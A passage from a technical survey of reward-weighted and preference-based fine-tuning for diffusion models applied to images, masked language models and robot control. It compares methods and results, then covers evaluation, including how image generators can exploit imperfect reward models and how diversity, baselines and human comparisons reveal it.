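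The evidence for DMPO is mixed. On the HPSv2 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li, Xu and colleagues report a PickScore of 21.95 and an ImageReward of 0.64, compared with 21.33 and 0.13 for Diffusion-DPO. In a study with 100 prompts, human raters also preferred DMPO's images to those of every other method. When Fu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented DMPO, they got 21.31 and 0.32, so the PickScore gain disappeared and the ImageReward gain shrank. They also found that the error on preferred images still rose. Their implementation may differ from the original in important details, since they had no official code and report a much lower learning rate. Adding their safeguard to DMPO gave the best scores in their comparison, 21.82 and 0.71.

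### Which data and budgets suit each method

The source of the training images is the most useful thing to check. If the images are clearly better than the model's own output, training on the preferred ones or weighting by reward is a strong, simple choice, because it moves the model toward the data as a whole. If they come from generators no better than the model, DPO is safer, because it learns from the differences between preferred and rejected images and mostly ignores their overall quality. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL show both cases.

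Pairs that mix sources need extra care. *RealDPO* (2025) uses real videos as the preferred samples to improve the movement in generated ones. Every pair then contains the difference between real and generated video, so that difference doesn't cancel. This helps when realism is the goal, but the model may also learn irrelevant differences such as camera shake or compression.

The choice also depends on the form of the labels. Pairwise comparisons suit DPO, and converting them to absolute good/bad labels loses information, since a good image can be labelled bad just because it was compared with an excellent one. When each image is rated separately, weighted regression and Diffusion-KTO fit better. Of the three methods, only weighted regression directly uses how much better one image is than another.

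When the labelling budget is small, fitting a reward model is usually the better choice. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that direct methods avoid errors from a badly specified reward model but need preference data for the fine-tuning itself, while a reward model can score new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training. Lee and colleagues used a reward model to get more use from their labels. D3PO used 40,000 new comparisons for one experiment, and these would be less useful for a different model.

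DPO needs modestly more compute than weighted regression. If a training pass again counts as three network evaluations, DPO needs eight per pair, for two training passes and two predictions from the frozen reference. Weighted regression needs six if it trains on both images and three if it drops the rejected one. With LoRA, the reference needs little extra memory, because switching off the added parameters restores the original network.

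A reasonable first choice for a fixed set of pairs from generators of similar quality is a short DPO run with LoRA, a constant noise-level factor and a limit on the rejected image's gradient. Training on the preferred images alone should be the baseline, since it takes less compute and has beaten plain Diffusion-DPO before. If a developer can generate and score new images with little compute, an online method such as DiffusionNFT, which also contrasts good and bad samples, is likely to improve the model more than another pass through the existing pairs.

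## Applying weighted objectives to text and robot control

Reward-weighted training can also be used for text and robot control, with some changes. Text tokens are discrete, so you can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to them and have to corrupt them in another way. Robot control requires a different kind of score, because it may not be clear whether an action was good or bad until many steps later.

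### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in hidden tokens. Its forward process replaces each token of a clean text x_0 with a mask symbol with probability t, so at t = 1 the whole text is hidden. The network sees the visible tokens on both sides of each gap and outputs a probability for every possible token at every hidden position. Its denoising loss uses log-probabilities instead of squared errors:

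L(θ; x_0, c) = −E[ (1/t) · Σ_k log f_θ( x_0^k | x_t, c ) ], summed over the hidden positions k

Here f_θ is the probability that the network gives to the correct token. To answer a prompt, the sampler starts from a fully hidden answer, predicts every token, keeps the most confident predictions and hides the rest again. Most experiments below use LLaDA, an open model of this kind with 8 billion parameters.

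Unlike an autoregressive model, a masked model can't compute the exact probability of a text in one pass. It can fill in the same text in many orders and several tokens at a time, and these choices affect the text's probability. Suppose the answer to a prompt is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and each word is one token. With both words hidden, an ideal network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. A sampler that fills in one word at a time writes "New York" half the time. A sampler that fills in both at once writes "New York" a quarter of the time and "New Angeles" just as often.

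The negative of the denoising loss is an ELBO, as it is for images. In this example it equals log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, which is the exact log-likelihood under the sampler that fills in one word at a time. But an estimate from a single random mask is very noisy. At t = 0.5, the estimate is −2.77 if both words are hidden and 0 otherwise.

The theorem on weighted losses has a counterpart for text. For each partly hidden text, the weighted loss is lowest when the network gives each token a probability equal to its share of the total weight. An ideal network trained on the reward-tilted distribution would learn the same probabilities. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for masked models.

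### The policy gradient in d1

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, introduced diffu-GRPO, which they describe as the first policy gradient for masked language models. It uses the clipped GRPO objective with a fast approximation of the answer's log-probability. To compute this, diffu-GRPO hides the whole answer, runs the network once and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This ignores any dependence between the tokens. If "New" and "York" each have probability 0.5 and always occur together, the approximation gives log 0.25 instead of log 0.5. LLaDA's own estimator averages over 128 random masks, which is too slow for a reinforcement-learning loop.

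The program also hides a different random part of the prompt for each update. This variation acts as regularisation, so the team could make more updates on each batch while training remained stable. The extra updates save a lot of time because generating answers takes many network passes. The full d1 recipe first trains LLaDA on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems and then applies diffu-GRPO.

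### The weights in wd1

Tang, Dolga and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with weighted regression and kept the one-pass estimate. Their objective has two KL penalties, one of strength λ toward the model that generated the answers, π_old, and one of strength β toward the original model. The ideal solution is

π*(x_0 | c) ∝ π_old(x_0 | c)^{λ/(λ+β)} · π_ref(x_0 | c)^{β/(λ+β)} · exp( A / (λ+β) )

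where A is the answer's advantage, not divided by a standard deviation. In the experiments they set β = 0 and λ = 1, so each round tilts the current model by exp(A), with no pull toward a fixed reference.

When all the answers to a hard puzzle are wrong, exponential weights still train the model to imitate them. wd1 therefore subtracts a second set of weights that emphasises the worst answers:

w_i = exp(A_i) / Σ_j exp(A_j) − exp(−A_i) / Σ_j exp(−A_j)

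For four answers with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the resulting weights are −0.61, −0.15, +0.15 and +0.61. If all rewards are equal, the two parts cancel and the model doesn't change. (The program takes the sums over all prompts in a batch, so the cancellation is only approximate in practice.)

These weights add up to zero, so the loss generally has no minimum and can keep falling as the probability of a bad token approaches zero. But negative weights are less dangerous here than with squared errors, where the gradient can grow. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Because the weights add up to zero, the gradient with respect to each logit is constant. This might help explain why wd1 tolerates large negative weights.

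The main argument for wd1 over diffu-GRPO is that wd1 needs no importance ratio. The ratio is the exponential of the difference between two estimated log-probabilities, so an error of 1 in that difference changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 3 by a factor of 20. Tang, Dolga and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in the objective grows exponentially with the estimation error for diffu-GRPO, but only linearly for wd1. This worst case is pessimistic, because Zhao and colleagues use the same masked prompt for the old and new models, so the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, however bad the estimate.

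Leaving out the ratio also saves computation, because the program doesn't need the old model's log-probabilities. A training step took 81 seconds with wd1 and 104 with d1. However, wd1 still has the bias of the one-pass estimate. The theorem applies to a loss averaged over all masking levels, but with this estimate the network trains only on fully hidden answers.

### Results on puzzles and mathematics

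Both teams used rewards that a program can check, so these experiments test the training objectives without the noise of human preferences. They trained a separate model for each of four tasks: 4 × 4 Sudoku, Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic on three given numbers), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). The table shows the percentage accuracy that Tang, Dolga and colleagues measured for answers of up to 256 tokens, including in their own runs of d1.

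| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaDA) | 6.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| diffu-GRPO | 16.1 | 27.0 | 80.7 | 34.4 |
| d1 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 78.2 | 34.4 |
| wd1 | 76.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 34.4 |
| wd1, up to 5,000 steps | 25.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 34.4 |
| wd1 without negative weights, up to 5,000 steps | 6.7 | 13.7 | 65.7 | 29.4 |

wd1's advantage is clear on Countdown. On Sudoku, most of the 59-point lead over d1 appeared between 5,000 and 12,500 training steps, so longer training may explain much of it. On the maths tasks there is no reliable advantage. Zhao and colleagues' own d1 scores, 81.1 on GSM8K and 38.6 on MATH500, are higher than wd1's.

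In the last row, the most relevant to weighted regression, training with exponential weights alone left accuracy unchanged on Sudoku and lowered it on the other three tasks. This is strong evidence against this setup, but the temperature was also high for these rewards. In Countdown, a correct answer earns 1 and a complete failure earns 0, so at λ = 1 the correct answer gets only 2.7 times the weight of the failure. Giving failures a weight of zero would have been a natural baseline. High temperature can't explain why accuracy fell below the original model's, since imitating its own answers should leave an ideal model unchanged. The one-pass estimate is a possible cause, because it trains the network to predict all tokens independently.

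Performance is sensitive to the balance between the two sets of weights. Sudoku accuracy was 25.6% with equal proportions, 14.1% when positive weights made up 60% of the mixture, and 11.8% when they made up 40%.

An extended version, wd1++, also trains on the complete answers that the sampler predicts at intermediate steps. It reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 with answers of up to 512 tokens, after only 20 training steps and 1,280 generated answers. The first version of wd1 scored 39.0% on MATH500 with LoRA and 43.6% with all the parameters trained, so most of the gain on that benchmark came with the switch to full-parameter training. The full-parameter runs also used a better system prompt.

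### Preference pairs and noisy margins in LLaDA 1.5

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model with DPO on 350,000 preference pairs in *LLaDA 1.5*. Their loss has the same structure as Diffusion-DPO's, with four ELBO estimates in place of four denoising errors. They were concerned about noise in the margin, the quantity inside the loss function. Because the function is curved, the noise doesn't average out. If the true margin is 0 but the estimates are +2 and −2 equally often, the average loss is 1.13 instead of 0.69.

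They reduce the noise by averaging over eight random masks per text, drawing a new t for each mask, and giving the trained model and the reference model the same masked texts. In the table below, "variance" means the variance of the estimated margin, HumanEval tests programming, and Arena-Hard tests answers to open-ended requests.

| Masks per text | Same masks for both models | Variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
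|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Using more masks helped on all three tests, but lower variance can't be the whole explanation. Four separate masks gave about 50 times the variance of one shared mask, yet higher scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard. Each extra mask also gives the network another view of the same pair, which may matter as much. Sharing masks is still sensible, since it requires no extra computation and raised the HumanEval score by four points.

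The final model improved on all nine benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points on one set of competition maths problems. The experiments don't show whether DPO was necessary, because the team reports no baseline with ordinary training on the preferred responses. That training might also have helped, since the team had replaced some responses in the dataset with outputs from stronger language models. The results aren't comparable with wd1's because LLaDA 1.5 is one general model trained on preferences, whereas wd1 produces a specialized model for each task.

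### Newer methods for masked language models

Several groups have since returned to the likelihood problem. In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that ELBO-based importance ratios are biased even when computed exactly, because the sampler keeps its most confident tokens and so draws from a different distribution than the ELBO describes. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the bound and the true likelihood negligible for a well-trained model. Both can be right, since the ELBO in the "New York" example is exact for a slow sampler but wrong for a fast one.

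GDSD, whose first author also led wd1, criticises wd1-style weighting as data-inefficient. It trains the network to match a shifted target instead. With β = 0, the loss is

E[ ( log f_θ(x_0 | x_t, c) − log f_old(x_0 | x_t, c) − A/λ + log Z(x_t) )² ]

Training should therefore raise a good answer's log-probability, or lower a bad one's, by a definite amount. Computing the normaliser Z(x_t) would require summing over all possible texts. Tang, Jiang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position, which doesn't change the probabilities. FlowAWR and DiffusionNFT make a similar change for images. Tang, Jiang and colleagues report gains over earlier ELBO-based methods of up to 19.6 percentage points on planning tasks with Dream-7B, and of 0.6 to 5 points with LLaDA.

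Other papers keep the policy gradient. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses clipped importance ratios estimated from the ELBO, and evaluates many blocks of text in one pass to keep this practical. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) estimates the policy loss at selected masking levels, aiming to better balance precision and computation. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, avoid the sequence likelihood by treating each denoising step as an action. They estimate each step's advantage by having the model complete the text in one pass, and use entropy to choose which steps to train on.

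*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) points to a limit that d1, wd1 and related methods share: they learn only from the current model's own answers.

### Diffusion policies and action values

A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that controls a robot. The condition c is the robot's current state, such as camera images or joint angles, and the sample x_0 is the next action or a short sequence of actions. Since actions are continuous numbers, the Gaussian forward process and squared error work as they do for images.

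A robot arm that moves quickly toward a cup may knock it over a second later, so the reward for the current action isn't enough to judge that action. Weighted methods therefore use the action value Q(c, x_0), the expected sum of future rewards after taking action x_0 in state c, with later rewards counting for less. The weight is exp(Q/λ), normalised for each state. A second network, the critic, learns Q from experience by matching its prediction to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Because the critic is learning Q during training, the weights keep changing and are unreliable early on.

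*FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods partly by which distribution they tilt. Tilting the previous policy corresponds to repeated rounds on a model's own images, and tilting the policy behind a fixed dataset corresponds to one round on existing images. Some methods tilt the uniform distribution over all actions, which would fail for images because almost every random image is noise. One of these methods, SDAC, starts from a noisy action x_t, draws several clean actions that could have produced it, and weights them by exp(Q/λ).

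### The FlowRL comparison

Gao and colleagues tested the main families of methods with shared code and, as far as possible, the same networks and settings. They trained each method on simulated walking and running tasks for one million steps with ten random seeds. SDAC and DPMD, which both use weighted regression, performed best overall and beat SAC, a standard method whose policy is a simple Gaussian. But SAC remained competitive on most tasks, and QVPO, which also uses weights, performed poorly and was unstable.

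The weighted methods were also the slowest to train, because they sample many candidate actions for each state. They ran 126 to 256 training steps per second, compared with 603 and 676 for two diffusion methods that use the gradient of Q, and 1,242 for SAC. They generated actions about as fast as the other diffusion policies, or faster.

SDAC's performance relative to SAC fell as the number of action dimensions grew, while the two gradient-based methods remained competitive. Gradient-based methods can improve every part of an action at once, whereas weighting can only choose among sampled actions, and random samples become less likely to include a good action as dimensions are added. Images have far more dimensions, but a pretrained image generator already produces plausible candidates. A pretrained robot policy might do the same for actions, so this result doesn't rule out weighting for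 such a policy.

Results on fixed datasets suggest the same conclusion. The weighted method QIPO averaged 86.0 over the nine datasets in the comparison, while IQL, an older offline method, averaged 77.0. The diffusion methods DAC and BDPO, which use value gradients or optimise the action value directly, averaged 93.9 and 95.2. QIPO's scores come from its original paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap.

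In robot simulations with 4,096 copies running in parallel, PPO with a simple Gaussian policy beat all three diffusion methods tested. None of the three used weighted regression. One of them, FPO++, estimates importance ratios from the denoising loss and occasionally collapsed. Gao and colleagues traced the collapses to samples with negative advantages, which make the optimisation unbounded, as negative weights do when training image models.

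### Other weighting functions in GeMPO

GeMPO, introduced earlier for its limited negative weights, also explains where different weighting functions come from. Let ρ be the factor by which the new policy changes an action's probability. Ma, Gao and colleagues maximise the average of ρQ − λf(ρ) over the old policy's actions, where f is a convex function that penalises change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

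f′(ρ) = ( Q − ν ) / λ

where ν keeps the average of ρ at 1. With f(ρ) = ρ log ρ, the penalty is the usual KL divergence and the weights are exponential. With f(ρ) = ρ² − 1, they are linear in Q and become zero below a cutoff. Other penalties give squared or other power weights. Choosing a weighting function therefore amounts to choosing how to penalise change.

The choice of weights made little practical difference in simulated locomotion. With SAC's score set to 100, exponential weights averaged 116.7, squared weights 117.0 and linear weights 113.2. Linear weights worked better when the reward rose steeply near its peak, and squared weights when it was flatter. Allowing slightly negative weights brought marginal gains on two tasks, much smaller than those in the DNA experiments described earlier.

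wd1's weights also did poorly in those DNA experiments, scoring 3.78 compared with 6.52 for exponential weights, the reverse of the result on text. GeMPO's negative weights have a lower limit and still average 1, whereas wd1's average 0. This may explain why the limited version helped on DNA, although wd1's settings might also have suited the task badly.

GeMPO sets its temperature automatically by limiting how far the weights can depart from equal weights. This has the same purpose as choosing an effective sample size and solving for λ. The best limit varied by task.

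### Learning from a planner

*DPMPC* (Ye and Elsheikh, 2026) applies weighted regression to a planner's actions, which are better than the policy's own. The planner controls the robot by simulating many possible action sequences in a learned model of the world and picking a good one. A diffusion model suggests sequences to the planner and is trained on the planner's choices with weights exp(A/(ηS)), where A is the advantage and S is a running estimate of the spread of the advantages. Dividing by S lets one temperature η work across tasks with different reward scales. The code also limits the weights to a fixed range.

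Repeated planning from the same state can produce good actions that are quite different from each other, which a Gaussian policy can't represent. Storing several planning results for each state lets the diffusion model learn this variety without running the planner at every update. Ye and Elsheikh report that this approach had the best average performance of the methods they compared on 14 simulated control tasks.

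### Human preferences for robot behaviour

The methods above take the task reward as given, but *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) learns it from people. It starts with a diffusion policy trained on human demonstrations, runs it in simulation and shows an annotator random pairs of states from those runs. The annotator picks the better state in each pair, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these choices to score single states. The reward for a sequence of actions is the sum of the scores of the states it leads to. Each reward model was trained on 1,024 pairs, far fewer than image reward models need, because each preference concerned one simple feature.

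The team then fine-tuned the policy with PPO, treating denoising steps as actions and adding a KL penalty toward the original policy. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the new preference was to keep out of one corner of the workspace. The policy apparently went from always entering the corner to always avoiding it, although the paper defines this measure differently in its text and its table. The success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run took about twice as long because the robot had to take a detour.

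When the preference agreed with the task, training improved both how well the robot met the preference and how often it succeeded. For a robot that stacks blocks, training on a preference for well-centred blocks reduced the final offset from 3.9 to 0.9 cm and raised the success rate from 88% to 92%. In the pushing task, a strong KL penalty left the policy's behaviour almost unchanged, while a weak one caused it to lose the ability to push the block, because the learned reward doesn't measure performance on the original task.

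Chen and colleagues didn't test weighted regression, but it could use the same reward. A developer would run the policy, weight each action sequence by the exponentiated sum of its states' scores, and also train on the original demonstrations with the ordinary denoising loss to preserve task performance. For preferences with delayed consequences, the weight should come from a critic instead.

### Adapting the image recipe

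Most of the advice on weights for images, such as centring rewards and matching the temperature to their spread, also applies to text and robots. Advice about samplers and noise levels doesn't transfer as well. Masked text models have no ODE sampler, so they can't get the speed-up that image models got from replacing the SDE with an ODE. Weighting noise levels as the ELBO does worked badly for images, but LLaDA's standard pretraining loss uses that weighting, and it worked in LLaDA 1.5.

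The harm from losing diversity also depends on the task. A Sudoku solver needs only one correct answer, and a robot often needs only one good action, so concentrating on the best output can be harmless after training. During training it is still risky, because a policy that always tries the same action can't discover a better one. People value variety in open-ended writing, so the safeguards developed for images are likely to matter just as much there.

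## Checking whether the fine-tuned model is better

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so training can raise the reward while making the images worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward as hackable if a model that maximises it can do worse on the true reward than the reference model from which training started. Nobody can compute the true reward, so a developer has to combine several imperfect checks.

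### Signs of reward hacking

The most obvious sign is a visible change that nobody asked for. When He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy alone, it produced the requested words, but the images were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. Other signs described earlier include the overly detailed images from ReFL and the DDPO images that had a number written in them instead of that many animals.

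The type of damage depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Training with HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well, while training with an object detector produced simple scenes centred on the named objects. Every reward led to distorted or duplicated objects, such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs. Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model, so diffusion models may show these failures in different proportions, but developers use the same rewards for both.

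Reward models often miss visible artefacts. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such artefacts. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half.

### What the scores measure

The first thing to check is the reward used in training, measured on held-out prompts with the sampler that users will run. If it stays flat, that suggests a problem with the weights, the temperature or the code. A rising reward shows that the optimisation works, but it is only weak evidence of better quality.

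The next check uses scores that played no part in training. GenEval relies on an object detector, has 553 prompts, and does not measure realism or style. Text accuracy, often called OCR (optical character recognition) accuracy, compares the words a program reads in the image with those in the prompt, and does not measure the rest of the picture. DrawBench is a list of 200 prompts with no score of its own, so its results depend on the reward model used with it.

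GenEval has also become less useful for comparing strong models. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images the GenEval evaluator had failed and judged 190 of them correct. This audit didn't cover images that had passed, so it can't be used to calculate a corrected score. But the difference between scores of 0.95 and 0.98 might partly reflect how well a model has adapted to GenEval's detector. *EPIC* relies mainly on a newer benchmark, GenEval2.

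Preference scorers can share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In an example from *Guidance Matters* (2026), raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPSv2 score from 31.45 to 32.60, even though the image had started to degrade. ImageReward also favours larger scales, but PickScore and the aesthetic predictor didn't do so consistently in this range. A fine-tuned model that has merely learned to imitate strong guidance could therefore improve on several scores.

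One can test for this by estimating the new model's effective guidance scale. Let Δ = v_ref(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, ∅) be the direction in which guidance pushes the original model. The effective scale at one step is

s_eff = ⟨ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, ∅), Δ ⟩ / ‖Δ‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The developer averages this over the sampling steps and compares the new model with the original at that scale. *Guidance Matters* applied the idea to eight sampling methods, and their win rates fell sharply. It didn't test fine-tuned models, but the calculation is the same.

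Vision-language judges can answer more specific questions. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), Gemini disagreed with the human consensus in 168 of 1,200 cases, just over half of which concerned composition or relations between objects. Judges are more reliable for ranking models than for judging single images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed less with people on individual images, but its ranking of models still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking.

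### Diversity within a prompt

The scores above rate one image at a time, so a model could do well on all of them by producing the same excellent picture for every seed. For this reason, Passaro and colleagues don't use ImageReward or PickScore to measure reward hacking. A developer should generate many images for each prompt, measure the diversity within each set, and then average over prompts. Pooling images from different prompts before measuring diversity can hide a collapse, because a cat and a car look different even if every cat is identical.

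The Vendi score expresses diversity as an effective number of distinct images. For n images, one computes the similarity of every pair, with 1 meaning identical, divides the resulting matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues μ_i. The score is

exp( −Σ_i μ_i log μ_i )

It is 1 if all the images are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

The earlier example model produces two types of image, 90% of one and 10% of the other. If images of the same type are identical and the two types have nothing in common, its Vendi score is 1.38. The score rises to about 1.7 in the reward-tilted distribution, where the rarer type has a 23% share, and falls to 1.00 after ten rounds without a penalty. A model that reversed the original shares would also score 1.38. The Vendi score can therefore detect a collapse, but checking whether the model still produces the original mix requires a separate measure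 of drift.

Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of a face generator before and after DDPO training. With CLIP features, the score fell from 10.34 to 4.55 after training on the aesthetic predictor. Training instead for small JPEG files raised it from 10.34 to 13.04. With raw pixels, the original model scored 2.80. The score tends to rise with the number of images, so two scores should be compared only when they use the same features and sample size.

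Comparisons of diversity also need models with similar rewards. Barceló and colleagues propose starting each training run from a partly noised image, which preserves its overall content. This kept the Vendi score at 9.89, but the aesthetic score rose only from 5.11 to 5.18, compared with 5.55 for DDPO. Much of the preserved diversity could reflect a smaller change to the model. The result is more convincing for a version that chose the starting noise level automatically, which reached an aesthetic score of 5.41 and a Vendi score of 9.59.

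General diversity measures can miss changes in who appears in the images. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the skin tones of generated people were from an even split across four categories. Training on ImageReward alone increased this distance from 0.57 to 0.66. Training on ImageReward, object detection and skin-tone balance together reduced it to 0.50 and kept most of the gain in ImageReward.

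### Human comparisons and unseen prompts

Blind human comparison is the most direct test of whether people prefer the new model. In *SCALE* (2026), 20 participants each judged 15 pairs of images. The study hid the models' names, randomised which image appeared on the left and allowed ties. If all 300 votes were independent, the margin of error around an even split would be about six percentage points. Votes from the same person are often related, so the real margin is probably wider.

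Human raters have biases too. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), participants chose among six shuffled images from six systems and tended to favour the most visually distinctive image over the one that best matched the prompt. Asking separately about prompt match, realism and overall preference should help. Raters also can't notice a loss of variety if they see only one image per model, so showing several is better, as Lee and colleagues did.

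The test prompts should include some that differ clearly from the training prompts. He et al. trained a model to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven. With an ordinary policy gradient, accuracy was 77% on the trained counts, 28% on ten objects and 15% on eleven. The original model scored 28%, 1% and 1% on the same tests. Some of the skill carried over, but testing only the trained counts would have greatly overstated the model's ability to draw the right number of objects.

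Gains in reward can shrink in the same way. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ReFL raised ImageReward by 1.12 on prompts like those used in training but by only 0.42 on PartiPrompts, a separate benchmark.

### How the baseline changes the conclusion

Fu and colleagues tested each fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the rewards it was trained on and on others it wasn't. The fine-tuned models in the table run without guidance, and the scores in the last three columns are for images generated from DrawBench prompts.

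| Model and training reward | GenEval | Text accuracy | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.204 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.240 | 4.99 | 0.40 |
| FlowAWR, GenEval | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.252 | 5.09 | 0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT, text accuracy | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.168 | 4.79 | −1.27 |
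| FlowAWR, text accuracy | 0.29 | 0.975 | 0.193 | 5.00 | −0.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, PickScore | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.316 | 6.19 | 1.31 |
| FlowAWR, PickScore | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.315 | 6.28 | 1.36 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.330 | 5.99 | 1.48 |
| FlowAWR, several rewards | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.341 | 6.04 | 1.51 |

When a model is trained with DiffusionNFT on text accuracy alone, most of its drop in GenEval and ImageReward relative to the guided original comes from turning off guidance. The guided original scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.85 on ImageReward. The unguided model that training started from scores 0.24 and −0.58, so turning off guidance lowered the scores by 0.39 and 1.43. After training, the scores are 0.20 and −1.27. Training therefore hardly changed GenEval but lowered ImageReward by a further 0.69.

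Whether fine-tuning appears to help or hurt can depend on whether the original model is run with guidance. FlowAWR's text-only model scores 0.29 on GenEval, which is better than the unguided original but much worse than the guided one. Training on GenEval alone improved text accuracy and ImageReward relative to the unguided original, but both stayed below the guided original's scores.

The unguided baseline is the right one for measuring the effect of training, but the guided baseline matters more to someone choosing a model, since they can already turn guidance on. Compared with the guided baseline, neither text-only model is a good general image generator. Running the fine-tuned models with guidance would also be worthwhile, since it might recover some of the lost quality.

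The guidance scale also needs tuning. According to *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026), the best constant scale for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ranges from 1 to 11.5, depending on the metric. A baseline that uses only the default scale could therefore score far below the original model's best result.

Fu and colleagues conclude that FlowAWR is less prone to reward hacking than DiffusionNFT. The text-only results fit this claim, but DiffusionNFT trained for 400 iterations with settings chosen for text, while FlowAWR trained for 260. With its general settings, DiffusionNFT had an ImageReward of −0.92 and a text accuracy of 0.89. A comparison at equal text accuracy, with both methods tuned, would be more convincing.

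The models trained on several rewards beat the guided original on every score in the table, so the choice of baseline no longer changes which model scores higher. FlowAWR first trains on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP's image–text similarity, then adds GenEval or text accuracy in later stages. The table's only scores not used in training are the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Even these aren't very independent of the training rewards, since training on PickScore alone had already raised both.

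The table also doesn't measure diversity. Passaro and colleagues tested the released multi-reward version of DiffusionNFT on GenEval prompts and found that its within-prompt diversity was 0.102, compared with 0.302 for the original model. A model can therefore improve on every quality score in such a table while losing about two-thirds of its diversity.

### Comparing costs fairly

Claims about speed depend on whether training is measured in steps or time. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the policy gradient converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, but DRaFT took less time because the amount of work per step differs between the two methods.

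Even comparisons in GPU-hours can mislead if the methods do different amounts of work per round. On FLUX.1-dev, Fu and colleagues report that one round of sampling and training took 1.59 GPU-hours with FlowAWR and 3.14 with TempFlow-GRPO, a policy gradient method. But TempFlow-GRPO made two updates per round and FlowAWR made one, so they used almost the same number of GPU-hours per update.

The number of reward queries matters most when scoring is expensive. FlowAWR's text-only run took about 34 GPU-hours. If each of its 260 updates used a new set of 1,152 images, the run needed about 300,000 reward queries. A text-recognition program can easily score that many images, but it would be unrealistic to have human raters do it.

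The most useful comparison is usually of the training time needed to reach a given reward and the diversity that remains. In Passaro and colleagues' comparison of the time needed to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, DiffusionNFT was 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and RAM at its quickest setting was 57 times as fast. Adding the MMD bonus to RAM reduced its speed-up to 41 times but preserved more diversity.

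The base model, prompts, resolution, sampler, number of sampling steps, guidance and hardware should also match. For example, part of AWM's headline speed-up came with changes to the sampler and guidance. Passaro and colleagues reduced AWM's batch size to match the other methods, because its default was 1.5 times as large. Each method also needs similar tuning, since the choice of settings alone changed DiffusionNFT's text accuracy by 0.09.

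### Limiting reward hacking during training

A penalty toward the original model can limit reward hacking, but it also slows learning. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates

U = (win rate under the trained reward) − (average win rate under other reward models)

where the win rate is the fraction of the batch that the image beats. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward. Then U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which suggests that its high reward may not reflect real quality. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest values of U.

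The method also resets the reference model to the current model whenever the two differ too much, or after a fixed number of steps. It multiplies only positive advantages by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so good images count for more if they are unusual.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 600 steps of training on text accuracy or 2,000 steps on GenEval.

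| Task and method | Trained score | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
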